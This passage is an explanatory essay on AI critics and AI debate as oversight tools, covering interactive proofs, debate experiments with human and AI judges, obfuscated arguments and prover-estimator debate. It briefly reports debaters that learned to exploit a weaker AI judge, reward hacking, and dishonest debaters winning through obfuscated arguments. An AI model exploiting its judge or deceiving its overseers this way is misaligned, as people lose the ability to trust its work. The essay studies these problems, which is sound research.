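Current models can write much better criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and were told that experts would check each one. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48.2% for the best human review.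 But its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than human reviews did. A second AI critic is therefore likely to add less than a second human critic.

A judge who can't tell good criticism from bad may be worse off with a critic than without one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites a 2025 test on 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's criticisms identified one. A model that reached both figures would have found about 19 errors and made nearly 300 other criticisms. Some of those may have been justified, but someone would have to check them all. Newer models may do better.

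A critic that finds nothing also leaves the judge in doubt, and theorists have looked for ways to make a failed search more informative.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

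This is an *interactive proof*, in which a checker with limited ability asks unpredictable questions of a more powerful prover, whom she needn't trust. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that a checker limited to quick calculations can use such questions to verify any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the search took. This includes many claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, such as the planner's claim that no tour of her customers is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Most computer scientists think the family of problems that can be checked this way is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

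The method works by turning the claim into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a legal brief. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, a version for claims in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The protocol relies on an opponent that has a reason to expose mistakes, instead of on the checker's random questions.

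Suppose one system claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. It divides the calculation into ten parts and states the result of each. An opposing system picks a part it believes is wrong, and the first system divides that part into ten again. After six rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less tidy example, in which two systems argue about a large change to a program. Their dispute narrows to which version of a library the program uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

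### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debate helped more in later experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that it raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the hidden text and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so part of the gain came from evidence the judges could trust regardless of the arguments. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text the same year, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

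*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims that people already hold opinions about, among people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims more accurately after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after.

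*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and many more with AI judges. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
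|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People voting in groups, with weighted votes | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but the changes for the adviser and Claude Sonnet 4 were not. In most settings, debate gave AI judges no gain comparable to people's.

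This is better evidence that debate helps human judges than that it makes them reliable. The judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from chance because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic, and after the debate they were still wrong 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that rise wasn't statistically significant.

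In group discussions among AI judges that were all copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. When the groups mixed different models, the opposite happened.

Carro and colleagues review other experiments from 2026. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, and the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. So far, debate seems to make a judge harder to exploit without making it safe to train against.

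### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if the honest side can say where the other side's argument goes wrong. Imagine a debate in 1890 about 2^67 − 1, which Lucas had proved composite without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, about 12.1 billion. She splits those numbers into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor.

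Bob knows from Lucas's work that one of Alice's claims must be false. To win under the original rules, he has to pick the false one, but he can't identify it without doing the work that later took Cole three years of Sundays. If he picks at random, he will choose a true claim and lose 999 times out of 1,000. Alice doesn't need to know which claim is false either. The judge can't reject long lists like hers, because an honest debater defending a number that really is prime might offer one that looks the same.

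Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters. It is a serious objection because a generator could learn to write such arguments without planning to deceive anyone, if training simply rewarded arguments that opponents fail to refute.

Prover-estimator debate requires the prover, rather than her opponent, to find an error. Alice, the prover, makes her 1,000 claims as before, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, say 99.9%. Alice must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Since she doesn't know which claim is false, she can't show that any of Bob's figures is far off. But together the figures imply that about one claim is false, which is enough for Bob to reject her conclusion. Brown-Cohen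 and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can defeat her on average.

Honest arguments can also fail under the new rules. If Alice were defending a real prime with the same kind of list, Bob could again give each claim a probability of 99.9%, and she would struggle to show that he was wrong. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. To prove that a number is prime, Alice could use one of the known short certificates. For a program, she could supply many tests that support each other, so that doubt about any one matters little.

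Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust unstable arguments when people have to judge the parts. A long Lean proof is extremely unstable, because one false step could ruin it, but Lean's kernel can check every step. Long chains of legal or philosophical reasoning are also unstable, and people have to judge their steps because no kernel can.

The protocol remains a theoretical proposal. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The theorem assumes that people answer the final small question correctly. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic mistakes.

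### Where new information comes from

A rubric can give the verifier knowledge that the generator lacks if the rubric comes from an expert or a reliable reference. A generator that writes its own rubric from memory is likely to omit the same points it omits from its answers. An AI judge that works from memory is the substitute most likely to repeat the generator's judgement, especially if both are strong, recent models. Giving the judge law reports or letting it run the code helps more than adding a second model's judgement, because the reports and the program's output do not depend on the models' judgement.

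Critics and debaters can help even when they have no more information than the generator, because their role gives them a reason to point out what it left out. If Ms Ortiz's AI-written brief ignores a contrary decision, a copy of the same model arguing for Mr Reed may well cite it, and the judge can read the decision for herself. But if a court overruled *Hale* last month and neither copy has access to recent decisions, both will treat it as good law, and the judge won't learn otherwise from their debate.
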